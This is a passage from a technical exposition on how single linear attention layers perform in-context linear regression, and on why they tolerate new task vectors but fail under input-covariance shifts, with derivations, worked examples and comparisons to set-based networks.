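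The claim that any $w$ will do requires long training prompts, and how long depends on the direction of $w$. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, derive the best matrix $A$ for training task vectors with an arbitrary covariance Ψ. Their formula becomes simple if Λ and Ψ have the same eigenvectors and the labels are exact. Take an eigenvector along which the inputs have variance λ and the task vectors have variance ψ. It contributes a share $s = \lambda\psi / \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Psi)$ of the variance of the training labels. With a long test prompt, the layer recovers the fraction

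$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac1N\left(1 + \frac1s\right)}$$

of the true coefficient in that direction. The training prompts must therefore be much longer than $1/s$.

If Λ and Ψ are both the identity, every direction has $s = 1/d$, and $N$ only has to be large compared with $d$. $N$ must be much larger for the skewed covariance with eigenvalues $1/i^2$ in 20 dimensions, where the strongest direction accounts for 63% of the label variance and the weakest for 0.16%. A layer trained on such inputs with $N = 40$ recovers 94% of a coefficient in the strongest direction, but only 6% in the weakest. If a test task vector points entirely in the weakest direction, the normalised error is about 0.89 however long the test prompt is. Random task vectors rarely produce such a large error, because the strong directions dominate their labels.

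In the extreme case, the training tasks never use some directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu et al., 2025) trains the layer on task vectors from a single $r$-dimensional subspace, with identity input covariance, and tests it on task vectors from a subspace rotated by an angle $\theta$. The trained layer projects the task vector $w$ onto the training subspace and discards the rest. With long prompts, the normalised error is $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees.

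Kwon and colleagues then draw half of the training tasks from a second subspace, orthogonal to the first. The layer learns to handle every mixture of the two, even though no training task mixes them. This is because $A$ depends on the training tasks only through their average covariance, which covers both subspaces. For $r = 5$ and exact labels, their bound guarantees a normalised error below 0.1 at every angle once the training prompts have 100 examples and the test prompts have at least as many. GPT-2, a transformer with softmax attention, behaved similarly in their experiments with cosine functions. After training on multiples of one cosine, it failed on other cosines, but after training on multiples of three separate cosines, it also predicted their mixtures.

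*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, allows the training subspaces to overlap and reaches the same condition, that test task vectors must lie in the span of the training task vectors. Giving the training task vectors even a little variance in the missing directions would in principle be enough, but the formula above shows that the training prompts might then have to be extremely long.

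### When training and test tasks have different covariances

Most task shifts are less drastic, and change only how much the task vectors vary along each direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, compute the layer's error for arbitrary task-vector covariances $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$, assuming the inputs have equal variance in all directions. The calculation allows for finite numbers of training prompts and of distinct training tasks, $k$. It becomes exact as the dimension $d$ grows with $k/d$, $N/d$ and the number of prompts over $d^2$ held fixed.

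The error is the sum of two parts. One depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The other is the misalignment error,

$$e_{\text{misalign}} = \frac1d \operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K).$$

The matrix $\mathcal K$ has the same eigenvectors as $C_{\text{train}}$, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so they are largest in the directions where the training tasks varied least. The proof of this ordering requires more than $d^2$ training prompts, but Letey and colleagues conjecture that the ordering holds in general. A simpler measure with the same ordering is $\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}} C_{\text{train}}^{-1})$, but it does not account for the error in estimating $C_{\text{train}}$ from finite data.

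A new task vector is harmless when the training tasks vary equally in all directions, because every $C_{\text{test}}$ with the same total variance then gives the same error. When the training variances are unequal, a task shift can even help. With more than $d^2$ training prompts, the error is lowest when all test tasks lie along the direction in which the training tasks vary most, rather than when they follow the training distribution.

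To see whether the measure applies beyond linear attention, Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLP layers on 20-dimensional problems, and tested it on tasks with many different covariances. The rank correlation between $e_{\text{misalign}}$ and the transformer's error was 0.99. But the simpler trace measure reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from the basic idea that error is higher on tasks along directions weakly represented in training. A measure based on centered kernel alignment, a standard way to compare representations, reached only 0.39. All the test covariances had the same eigenvectors as $C_{\text{train}}$, so the experiment did not examine rotated task distributions.

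The theory also contradicts the usual advice to train on as many different tasks as possible. In one example with $d = 120$, the variance of the training tasks declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. When the test tasks came from the same distribution, the error fell as $k$ increased. When the test tasks were concentrated in poorly aligned directions, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout. Letey and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between specialisation and generalisation, because more samples from a distribution fit the layer more closely to it.

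When $k$ is small, training on tasks that are more concentrated in the leading directions than the test tasks can give lower error than matching the test distribution, because the layer learns a few important directions well instead of many badly. This advantage shrinks as $k$ grows, and too much concentration increases the error.

The best single linear layer depends on the training tasks only through their mean and covariance, because its loss is quadratic in $w$. The shape of the task distribution may matter more in other models. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that, in regression experiments with 64 examples per prompt, training on heavy-tailed task distributions gave lower errors than training on lighter-tailed ones under large task shifts, but higher errors under small shifts.

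### Tasks with a shared mean

So far the task vectors have had mean zero. If they instead vary around a common vector $\bar w$, a good predictor would learn $\bar w$ in training and use the examples only to estimate the difference from it. Linear attention alone cannot do this, because its gradient step always starts from zero.

A transformer block also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett show that even a purely linear MLP after the attention layer solves the problem. The best such block predicts

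$$\hat y = \bar w \cdot x_{\text{query}} + x_{\text{query}}^\top A\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (y_i - \bar w \cdot x_i)\,x_i\right),$$

which is one preconditioned gradient step that starts from $\bar w$. Its error does not depend on $\bar w$ at all. Without the MLP, the error is higher by at least $\frac{2}{3(M+1)}\,\bar w^\top \Lambda \bar w$.

This gap shrinks as prompts grow, but it can be large at ordinary lengths. With $d = 20$, 40 examples per prompt, identity covariances and a mean of 10 in every coordinate, the bound is about 32.5. Attention alone therefore does worse than always predicting $\bar w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$, which ignores the examples and has an error of only 20. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett trained a six-layer GPT-2 model in this setting and found a loss of 0.013 with its MLP layers and 8.871 without them. With a mean of zero, the losses were 0.003 and 0.024.

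With the MLP, the block's error on finite prompts still depends on the task, but it grows with the distance of $w$ from $\bar w$ instead of from zero. If $\bar w$ is far from zero, a task near zero is therefore far from the tasks the block handles best, even though attention alone has a small absolute error on it.

### Labels with several coordinates

Robustness to new tasks also depends on each label being a single number. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, study labels that are vectors, $y_i = B x_i$, with a new invertible matrix $B$ for each prompt. The linear attention layer now has two matrices to learn, $P$ and $Q$, and with long prompts it predicts

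$$\hat y = P B \Lambda Q\, x_{\text{query}} .$$

The choice $P = I$ and $Q = \Lambda^{-1}$ is right for every $B$. But if all the training matrices are diagonal, then $P = K$ and $Q = \Lambda^{-1}K^{-1}$ fit them equally well for any invertible diagonal $K$, because diagonal matrices commute and $KBK^{-1} = B$. Let $K$ have entries 1 and 2, and let the test task swap the two input coordinates:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad KBK^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

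The layer halves one output coordinate and doubles the other, even though the input covariance is unchanged and the layer had zero training error. This cannot happen when labels are single numbers, because $P$ is then also a single number and commutes with every matrix.

Cole and colleagues call a training distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if all weights that are optimal for the training tasks, in the limit of long prompts, are also optimal for the test tasks. Under this condition, the penalty for a change of task distribution falls as $1/M$. The condition holds for any test distribution of suitably bounded matrices if only multiples of the identity commute with all the products $B_1 B_2^{-1}$, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are training matrices. Tasks that are all diagonal in the same coordinates fail this requirement, no matter how many there are.

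The experiments used $d = 10$ and 5,000 training tasks. When the training matrices had random eigenvectors, the errors on shifted tasks nearly matched those on familiar tasks as the test prompts got longer. Cole and colleagues then trained only on multiples of the identity, which leaves $K$ undetermined. A layer that started near $P = Q = I$ still generalised to more varied tasks, but one that started near $P = K$ and $Q = K^{-1}$, for a random diagonal $K$, did markedly worse.

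## Why does a new input covariance break the prediction?

With long prompts, the layer copes with new task vectors because $A \approx \Lambda^{-1}$ nearly cancels the covariance of the test inputs. If that covariance is Λ′ instead of Λ, the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\Lambda' w$, and the layer predicts

$$\hat y \approx x_{\text{query}}^\top \Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w .$$

The right answer is $x_{\text{query}}\cdot w$, so the prediction matches it for every query and every task vector only if $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'$ is the identity, which means Λ′ = Λ. When the covariances differ, $\Lambda^{-1}$ does not cancel Λ′, and Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason covariate shifts harm the layer when task and query shifts do not.

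The layer can still predict correctly for some task vectors. In the earlier example with a doubled first coordinate, it predicted 7 instead of 4 because it multiplied the first coefficient by four and left the second unchanged. If $w$ had pointed along the second axis, the prediction would have been correct.

### The size of the error

The layer acts as if the task vector were $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' w$, so its estimate is off by $(I - \Lambda^{-1}\Lambda')w$. Squaring the resulting prediction error and averaging over queries with covariance Λ′ and standard Gaussian task vectors gives

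$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(I-\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda')^\top \Lambda' (I-\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda')\right].$$

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives a formula for deeper models that reduces to this one for a single layer.

The trace is easiest to read when Λ and Λ′ have the same eigenvectors. Let $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_k'$ be the training and test variances along the $k$-th eigenvector, and let $r_k = \lambda_k'/\lambda_k$. The layer multiplies the true coefficient in that direction by $r_k$, and the error becomes

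$$\sum_k \lambda_k' \,(r_k - 1)^2 .$$

Always predicting zero gives an error of $\sum_k \lambda_k'$. The normalised error is therefore an average of $(r_k-1)^2$, weighted by the test variance in each direction.

Increases in variance are much more harmful than decreases. If the variance along a direction falls, $r_k$ is between 0 and 1, and the layer underestimates the coefficient. At worst, it ignores that direction, which is equivalent to predicting a coefficient of zero. If the variance rises, the layer overestimates the coefficient, and the error can grow without limit. Once $r_k$ exceeds 2, the layer does worse in that direction than if it had predicted zero.

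The threshold of 2 is the usual stability limit of gradient descent. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta h$, which shrinks the error only if $\eta h < 2$. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding condition for least squares, with the largest squared singular value of the data matrix in place of $h$. In the trained layer, $1/\lambda_k$ is the step size and $\lambda_k'$ is the curvature, so their product is $r_k$. The step starts at $w = 0$, and when $r_k > 2$ it overshoots and ends further from the solution than it began.

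If Λ and Λ′ have different eigenvectors, the relevant directions are the vectors $v$ that satisfy $\Lambda' v = r\Lambda v$ for some number $r$. For each such vector, $v \cdot x$ has $r$ times its training variance, and the layer multiplies a task vector along $v$ by $r$. The normalised error is again a weighted average of $(r-1)^2$ over these directions.

### Inputs on a different scale

The simplest covariate shift multiplies every input by a constant $c$. Then $\Lambda' = c^2\Lambda$, every ratio equals $c^2$, and the prediction is $c^2$ times the right answer. One factor of $c$ comes from the inputs in the average of $y_i x_i$ and the other from their labels. The query also grows by $c$, but so does its true label. The normalised error is therefore $(c^2-1)^2$. It is only about 0.04 when inputs are 10% larger than in training, but it reaches 1 at $c = \sqrt 2$, which is no better than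 predicting zero, and 9 at $c = 2$.

von Oswald and colleagues observed this kind of failure in an early experiment. They trained a single linear attention layer on prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions, with every input coordinate uniform between −1 and 1, and then changed the range at test time. The layer's loss grew quickly outside the training regime. So did the loss of one explicit gradient step whose step size they had tuned for the original range, and the two losses were the same. They explain both by the higher curvature of problems with larger inputs.

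On shorter prompts, the outcome also depends on whether the test prompts are longer than the training prompts. If $M = N$, training has already chosen the best matrix for prompts of that length, so multiplying all its predictions by a constant cannot improve them. Let $e_0$ be the normalised error without a shift. After the inputs grow by a factor $c$, it is exactly

$$e_0 + (1-e_0)(c^2-1)^2 .$$

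This is lowest at $c = 1$ and reaches 1 at $c^2 = 2$, whatever the prompt length.

If $M > N$, however, modestly larger inputs can reduce the error, because short training prompts make the layer shrink its predictions and larger inputs scale them back up. The table gives normalised errors for $d = 20$ and Λ = I.

| Scale $c$ | $N, M \to \infty$ | $N = M = 40$ | $N = 40$, $M \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
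| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.37 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 42 | 24 |

In the last column, the layer recovers 0.656 of each coefficient when there is no shift. Scaling the inputs by $c = 1.2$ multiplies this by 1.44, to 0.94. The error vanishes at $c \approx 1.23$ and passes 1 at $c \approx 1.75$. At $c = 1.2$, the increase from scaling mostly offsets the layer's original underestimate, so testing only this value could wrongly suggest that the layer benefits from covariate shift.

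A uniform change of scale is also easy to correct outside the model by dividing its predictions by $c^2$. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, analyse a similar correction for an approximate form of softmax attention. They adjust the temperature, a number that divides the attention scores. For a model trained with identity covariance and tested on noiseless prompts with inputs scaled by $c$, their best temperature is approximately $c^2(1 + d/M)$. The $d/M$ term adds some shrinkage because short prompts give noisy estimates, and it disappears as the prompts get longer.

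### Inputs with their axes swapped

Now let the layer train on inputs with variances 4 and 1 along the two axes, and test it on inputs with variances 1 and 4:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda^{-1}\Lambda' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total variance and the condition number are the same as before, but the layer now recovers a quarter of the first coefficient and four times the second. With $w = (1, 3)$ and the query $(1, 1)$, it predicts $0.25 + 12 = 12.25$ instead of 4. Averaged over standard Gaussian task vectors, the error is

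$$1\cdot(0.25-1)^2 + 4\cdot(4-1)^2 = 0.5625 + 36 \approx 36.6 .$$

Predicting zero would give an error of 5, so the normalised error is about 7.3. OLS makes no error once the prompt contains two linearly independent inputs.

Longer test prompts barely help. After training on very long prompts, the layer has an expected error of about 40.2 with 40 test examples and 36.6 with an unlimited number. More examples give the layer a better estimate of $\Lambda' w$, which it then multiplies by the wrong matrix. For labels with several coordinates, Cole and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error under covariate shift that includes the size of $\Lambda - \Lambda'$. Unlike the penalty for a task shift, this term does not shrink as the test prompts get longer. The exact formula for scalar labels proves that the error remains, which an upper bound alone cannot do.

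The error stays large even when the query keeps its training distribution. If only the labelled inputs have their axes swapped, the error is $4 \cdot 0.75^2 + 1 \cdot 3^2 = 11.25$, more than twice that of predicting zero.

Dividing the predictions by a single number can reduce the error in this example but cannot remove it. The best divisor, about 3.9, lowers the normalised error from 7.3 to 0.18. The error falls this far because the divisor makes the second direction's coefficient nearly right, and that direction carries four-fifths of the label variance. But the layer then recovers only 6% of the first coefficient. No divisor can correct both, because division leaves the second coefficient 16 times too large relative to the first.

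No single divisor can correct a covariance shift that leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Λ and Λ′ then have equal determinants, so the determinant of $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda'$ is 1 and the ratios $r$ multiply to 1. A single divisor works only if all the ratios are equal, which here means that they all equal 1 and the covariance has not changed.

Swapping the axes is the same as rotating the covariance by 90 degrees. Smaller rotations of the same training covariance give the following normalised errors:

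| Rotation | 0° | 10° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 7.3 |

At 30 degrees, the layer already does only slightly better than predicting zero. Bordelon and colleagues illustrate the effect by gradually rotating the covariance at random, keeping its eigenvalues fixed. The error increases as the covariance moves away from the one used in training.

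### Why the layer is not running least squares

Suppose we convert a prompt's inputs from metres to centimetres. Every input, including the query, becomes 100 times larger, while the labels stay the same. The OLS coefficients become 100 times smaller, so the OLS prediction does not change, but the linear attention layer's prediction becomes 10,000 times larger.

OLS solves for $w$, and its prediction stays the same when each $x$ is replaced with $Tx$, for any invertible matrix $T$. The fitted coefficients change to compensate. The layer's prediction becomes $x_{\text{query}}^\top T^\top A T\,(\text{average of } y_i x_i)$, which is generally different, even though the two prompts contain the same information about the query's label. Zhang and colleagues' test with scaled inputs is a special case.

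One might suspect that better training would have found OLS. It could not have, because no setting of the layer's weights computes OLS on every prompt. To see this, keep the labels fixed and multiply all the inputs by $c$. The layer's output is a sum of products of entries of the prompt matrix, and every product contains an entry of the query. The output therefore has the form

$$\alpha c + \beta c^2 + \gamma c^3 ,$$

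where α, β and γ depend on the weights and the original prompt. The OLS prediction is the same for every $c$. Since the polynomial has no constant term, it can match that prediction at all scales only if the prediction is zero. Mahankali and colleagues rule out ridge regression for a related reason: the regression coefficients that their layer produces are at most quadratic in the example inputs.

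The layer runs a single preconditioned gradient step, and it runs that step correctly on every prompt, familiar or not. Liu and colleagues propose judging such claims by numerical generality, meaning whether a procedure applies broadly across problem instances. They distinguish this from statistical generalisation within or outside a training distribution. By this standard, von Oswald and colleagues' experiment with wider inputs is evidence that the layer has learned a gradient step, because the layer and the gradient step continued to agree where both performed badly. It is also evidence that the layer has not learned OLS, which would have performed well there.

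### Should anyone expect the layer to succeed?

One could object that no learner should be expected to perform well outside its training distribution. The layer was trained on only one input covariance, so it was reasonable for it to learn a matrix tuned to that covariance. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that, although the failure may seem surprising given how well OLS does on the same prompts, both their layer and Garg and colleagues' transformers were trained on a single input distribution.

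A new input covariance makes the prompt unlike those in training, but the regression problem inside it is no harder to solve. In ordinary supervised learning, a covariate shift can be hard because the training data may have no labelled examples in the region where the test inputs fall. Here the prompt supplies labelled examples from the new distribution, and the query comes from that distribution too.

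Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of which shifts cause large errors. The layer tolerates task vectors with much larger norms than any in training, but doubling the inputs can make its error several times larger than that of predicting zero.

Training can favor OLS even when every prompt has the same input covariance. With training prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, for instance, the layer makes errors even on inputs with the training covariance, while OLS makes none. A model able to compute OLS would therefore have a lower training loss. This advantage disappears with infinitely long training prompts, because the fixed matrix $\Lambda^{-1}$ and OLS both have zero loss.

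The objection does limit how far the result extends. The failure of one linear layer is weak evidence about a larger model that can compute something closer to a matrix inverse, even if that model also trained on a single covariance. It also doesn't show how much the layer would improve if the covariance varied between training prompts. The scaling argument shows that the layer can't compute exact OLS, whatever data it trains on, but the layer might still learn a matrix that works tolerably well across the covariances in its training data.

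## Does training on many covariances repair a single linear layer?

Training on varied covariances can make the layer's errors much smaller, but it cannot remove them. Zhang and colleagues show this with a second theorem. The only change to the training data is that each prompt has its own covariance matrix Λ, and both the labelled inputs and the query come from a Gaussian with that covariance. The matrices are diagonal, so only the variances along fixed axes change. These variances are independent, positive random variables with finite third moments. Test prompts get their covariances from the same distribution, so they are no longer of a kind missing from training.

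### One matrix for every covariance

Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, from the same form of starting weights and by a similar argument. The off-diagonal entries of the learned matrix decay to zero during training, and the limit is

$$A = \mathbb{E}[\Lambda^2]\left(\left(1+\frac1N\right)\mathbb{E}[\Lambda^3] + \frac1N\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda^2]\right)^{-1},$$

where the averages run over the training covariances. If Λ is the same in every prompt, this is the matrix from the first theorem. If the training prompts are very long, it becomes

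$$A = \mathbb{E}[\Lambda^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\Lambda^3]^{-1}.$$

One might have expected the inverse of the average covariance instead. To see where the higher powers come from, take a single axis, let λ be the variance along it in a given prompt, and let $a$ be the corresponding diagonal entry of $A$. With long prompts, the layer recovers $a\lambda$ times the true coefficient, so its squared error along that axis is $\lambda(a\lambda-1)^2$. Averaged over prompts, this is

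$$a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3] - 2a\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2] + \mathbb{E}[\lambda],$$

which is smallest at $a = \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]/\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]$.

This value is an average of the ideal settings $1/\lambda$, with each prompt weighted by $\lambda^3$, so prompts with large variances dominate it. Their labels are larger, and an $a$ that is too big for them makes the layer overshoot, which adds more to the loss than any other kind of error. As a result, the layer underestimates the coefficients in most prompts.

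### An example with exponential variances

In Zhang and colleagues' example, each variance λ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The averages of λ, λ² and λ³ are then 1, 2 and 6, so $a = 1/3$, and the layer recovers $\lambda/3$ of each coefficient. Zhang and colleagues find that the prediction, averaged over new covariances with the query held fixed, is one third of the right answer.

Results vary widely around the average. The layer recovers the coefficient correctly only along an axis where the variance λ is 3. About 95% of variances are smaller than that, and for the 63% that are below 1, the layer recovers less than a third of the coefficient.

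It might seem that multiplying every prediction by three would solve the problem. This would indeed make the average prediction correct, but the mean squared error per axis would be $6 - 4 + 1 = 3$, three times that of always predicting zero. The low average is a symptom of the compromise, and a better measure of the failure is the error that remains at the best $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] - \frac{(\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2])^2}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} .$$

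For exponential variances this is $1 - 4/6 = 1/3$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\lambda] = 1$, the normalised error is also 1/3. (It is a coincidence that $a$ has the same value. If the variances were uniform between 0 and 2, $a$ would be 2/3 and the error 1/9.)

With $d = 20$ and 40 examples per prompt in training and testing, a layer trained on many covariances has a normalised error of 0.45, compared with 0.34 for a layer trained and tested on the identity covariance. As the prompts grow, the first error falls only to 1/3, while the second falls to zero.

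Training on many covariances also does not make the layer more tolerant of inputs on a larger scale than in training. If every test variance doubles, its normalised error rises to exactly 1, the same as for a layer trained on very long prompts with a single covariance. If every variance quadruples, the error is 6.3.

### When the remaining error is zero

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the remaining error is almost never zero. Writing λ² as the product of $\lambda^{1/2}$ and $\lambda^{3/2}$ gives

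$$(\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2])^2 = \left(\mathbb{E}[\lambda^{1/2}\lambda^{3/2}]\right)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[\lambda]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3].$$

The two sides are equal only if $\lambda^{3/2}$ is a fixed multiple of $\lambda^{1/2}$, which means λ never changes. Any variation in λ along an axis therefore leaves some error along that axis, even with unlimited training prompts and unlimited examples in each.

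Training leaves the layer's other weights at zero, and nonzero values would not lower this error. They can add terms proportional to $w$, but a different $A$ could produce the same terms. They can also add terms that stay the same when $w$ changes sign, but these only add error because the correct answer changes sign with $w$.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the standard Gaussian task vectors either. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, draw task vectors with covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, as Mahankali and colleagues do. The same calculation then gives a normalised error of

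$$1 - \frac{(\mathbb{E}[\lambda])^2}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]},$$

which is again zero only for a constant λ. For exponential variances it is 1/2.

### Why no weights can work

A scaling argument like the one that ruled out exact OLS leads to the same conclusion without any averages. This time, multiply the whole prompt matrix by $c$, labels included, so that the task vector stays the same and the right answer becomes $c$ times as large. The layer's output, however, is a product of three copies of the prompt matrix and some fixed weights, so it grows by $c^3$. If the original prediction was $p$ and the right answer was $y$, the layer is right on the scaled prompt only when

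$$c^3 p = c\,y .$$

Unless $y$ is zero, at most one positive $c$ satisfies this.

A compromise between two input scales doesn't help much. If the layer predicts 40% of the right answer on one prompt, it predicts 160% when the inputs in that prompt are doubled. The error is 60% in both cases, and any other compromise does worse on one of the two prompts. Gatmiry and colleagues use this kind of scaling argument to derive lower bounds on the depth of multi-layer models, whose outputs are polynomials of higher degree in $c$. They note that the argument also applies when a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on the attention scores, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

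Covariances can also change shape without changing size. In the earlier example with swapped axes, a layer trained on variances 4 and 1 had a normalised error of 7.3 on prompts with variances 1 and 4. Suppose half the training prompts have the first covariance and half have the second. The two variances are no longer independent, but the calculation for each axis is the same, and the best matrix is about $0.26\,I$. The normalised error is then 0.11 on both kinds of prompt, down from 7.3 on the swapped prompts but up from zero on the original ones. With $w = (1, 3)$ and the query $(1, 1)$, the layer predicts 1.83 for the first covariance and 3.40 for the second, while the right answer is 4 for both.

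*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) describes the output of a linear-attention model with $L$ layers as a matrix polynomial of degree at most $L$ in the prompt's input covariance. This limits a single layer because the relevant part of its polynomial is $A\hat\Lambda$, and no fixed $A$ can make that product the identity for two different covariances. Random rotations of a fixed covariance cause the same difficulty, and Bordelon and colleagues find that extra layers then help even when prompts are infinitely long.

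### An exception

A single layer can handle changing covariances if the task vector changes with them in the right way. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (Barnfield, Sen and Sur, 2026) studies a model in which every prompt has a hidden vector $m$. Each input is a random multiple of $m$ plus standard Gaussian noise, and its label is proportional to that multiple. The input covariance is therefore $I + mm^\top$, and the best linear predictor always points along $m$.

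In this model, the average of $y_i x_i$ also points along $m$, and the layer only has to multiply it by $1/(1+\lVert m\rVert^2)$. A fixed matrix can do this if the length of $m$ is the same in every prompt. For example, if $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 3$, the inputs have variance 4 along $m$ and 1 in every other direction, and $A = I/4$ gives the best possible prediction for any direction of $m$, once the test prompt is long enough. The covariance differs from prompt to prompt, but the layer needs to invert only one eigenvalue, which is always 4.

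If the length of $m$ varies continuously, however, the layer fails on almost every prompt. Barnfield and colleagues show that a correct layer would need a fixed matrix that multiplies $m$ by exactly $1/(1+\lVert m\rVert^2)$, which would make that number an eigenvalue of the matrix. A $d \times d$ matrix has at most $d$ eigenvalues, and a continuously varying length has zero probability of producing one of these values. Their result holds for every choice of weights, whether or not training could reach them.

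With long prompts and exact labels, a single layer needs one matrix $A$ that turns $\Lambda w$ back into $w$ for every covariance $\Lambda$ and task vector $w$. Zhang and colleagues draw $w$ independently of $\Lambda$ and in all directions, so one $A$ can do this only if $\Lambda$ is the same in every prompt.

### Narrow training data or limited expressive power?

When a layer trained on one covariance fails on another, the training data may have been too narrow for the layer to learn a general method, or the layer may be unable to represent one. The second theorem isolates the latter explanation because the test covariances come from the training distribution, the loss averages over infinitely many prompts, and gradient flow reaches the global minimum. More data, a better mix of prompts from the same distribution, or longer training would therefore not reduce the error.

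Narrow training data still matters. The table compares the two effects using normalised errors in the limit of long prompts, for test variances with mean 1. The middle column is for a layer trained only on variance 1, and the last column is for a layer trained on the same distribution of variances as the test prompts.

| Distribution of test variances | Trained on variance 1 only | Trained on the test distribution |
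|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Exponential | 3 | 0.33 |
| Log-normal (the logarithm of the variance has variance 1) | 15.6 | 0.63 |

Better training data can remove the difference in error between the middle and last columns. The error left in the last column comes from the layer's limited expressive power. For mild variation, most of the error comes from this limit, but the error is small. For exponential variances, varied training removes eight-ninths of the error, mainly because a smaller $A$ prevents the layer from overshooting on high-variance prompts. The layer still does not adjust to each prompt's covariance.

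These limits apply to one layer of linear attention. Larger models may use varied training data better. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 models trained on varied covariances came closer to OLS on high-variance prompts than those trained on a single covariance.

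## Do set-based networks and MLPs cope better with shifted inputs?

A single linear attention layer fails on new covariances because it only averages $y_i x_i$ over the prompt and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. A network that could also compute and invert the prompt's input covariance would not have this problem. A set-based MLP, which has no attention, is one of the simplest architectures capable of this. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning Under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) compared set-based MLPs with transformers on shifted inputs and found that the MLPs were less robust.

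### Averaging a code for each example

The set-based network treats the examples as an unordered set. An MLP, written ψ, turns each example into a vector called a code. The network averages the codes, and further MLPs, written together as ρ, turn the average and the query into a prediction:

$$\hat y = \rho\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \psi(x_i, y_i),\; x_{\text{query}}\right).$$

The order of the examples cannot affect the output, and the same weights work for prompts of any length. The design is also called *Deep Sets*, and *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) uses it under the name "conditional neural process".

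The trained linear attention layer is a special case, in which the code is $y_i x_i$ and ρ multiplies the average by $A$ and takes the inner product with the query. OLS needs one more average. If the code contains both $x_i x_i^\top$ and $y_i x_i$, the network's average contains $\hat\Lambda$ and $\hat\Lambda w$, and ρ only has to compute

$$x_{\text{query}}^\top \hat\Lambda^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\right).$$

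In ten dimensions this takes a code of 65 numbers, 55 for the symmetric matrix and 10 for the vector.

Such a network recomputes $\hat\Lambda$ for each prompt, so in the earlier example with a doubled first coordinate it would still predict 4, whereas the layer with a fixed matrix predicted 7.

MLPs with ReLU activations cannot multiply or invert exactly, because their output is piecewise linear in their input. A large enough network can still approximate both operations as closely as desired on any bounded set of prompts whose covariance stays away from singular. Limited expressiveness, which caused linear attention to fail, therefore would not explain a set-based network's failure on moderately shifted inputs.

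### Inputs with a new mean

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz used ten-dimensional inputs, drawn from a standard Gaussian in training. At test time they moved the mean of every coordinate from 0 to 2 for a mild shift and to 4 for a severe one. They trained set-based networks of five depths and GPT-2-style transformers with 12 and 16 layers, and compared them using both exact and noisy labels.

Without a shift, both the transformers and the set-based networks learned in context, but the transformers followed OLS more closely. Under the mild shift, the set-based networks degraded more than the transformers. Under the severe shift, both did badly. A model's rank on familiar inputs did not predict its rank on shifted ones, so the depth with the lowest error on the training distribution may not give the most robust network.

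OLS is a fair standard throughout because changing the input mean does not make the regression harder. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and long prompts, OLS has an error of about $\sigma^2 d/M$ beyond the noise for any input mean.

Moving the mean leaves the covariance, in the usual sense of variation around the mean, equal to the identity. Linear attention nevertheless responds as if the covariance had changed, because it never subtracts the mean. The average of $y_i x_i$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]w$, and for inputs with mean $m$ and identity covariance,

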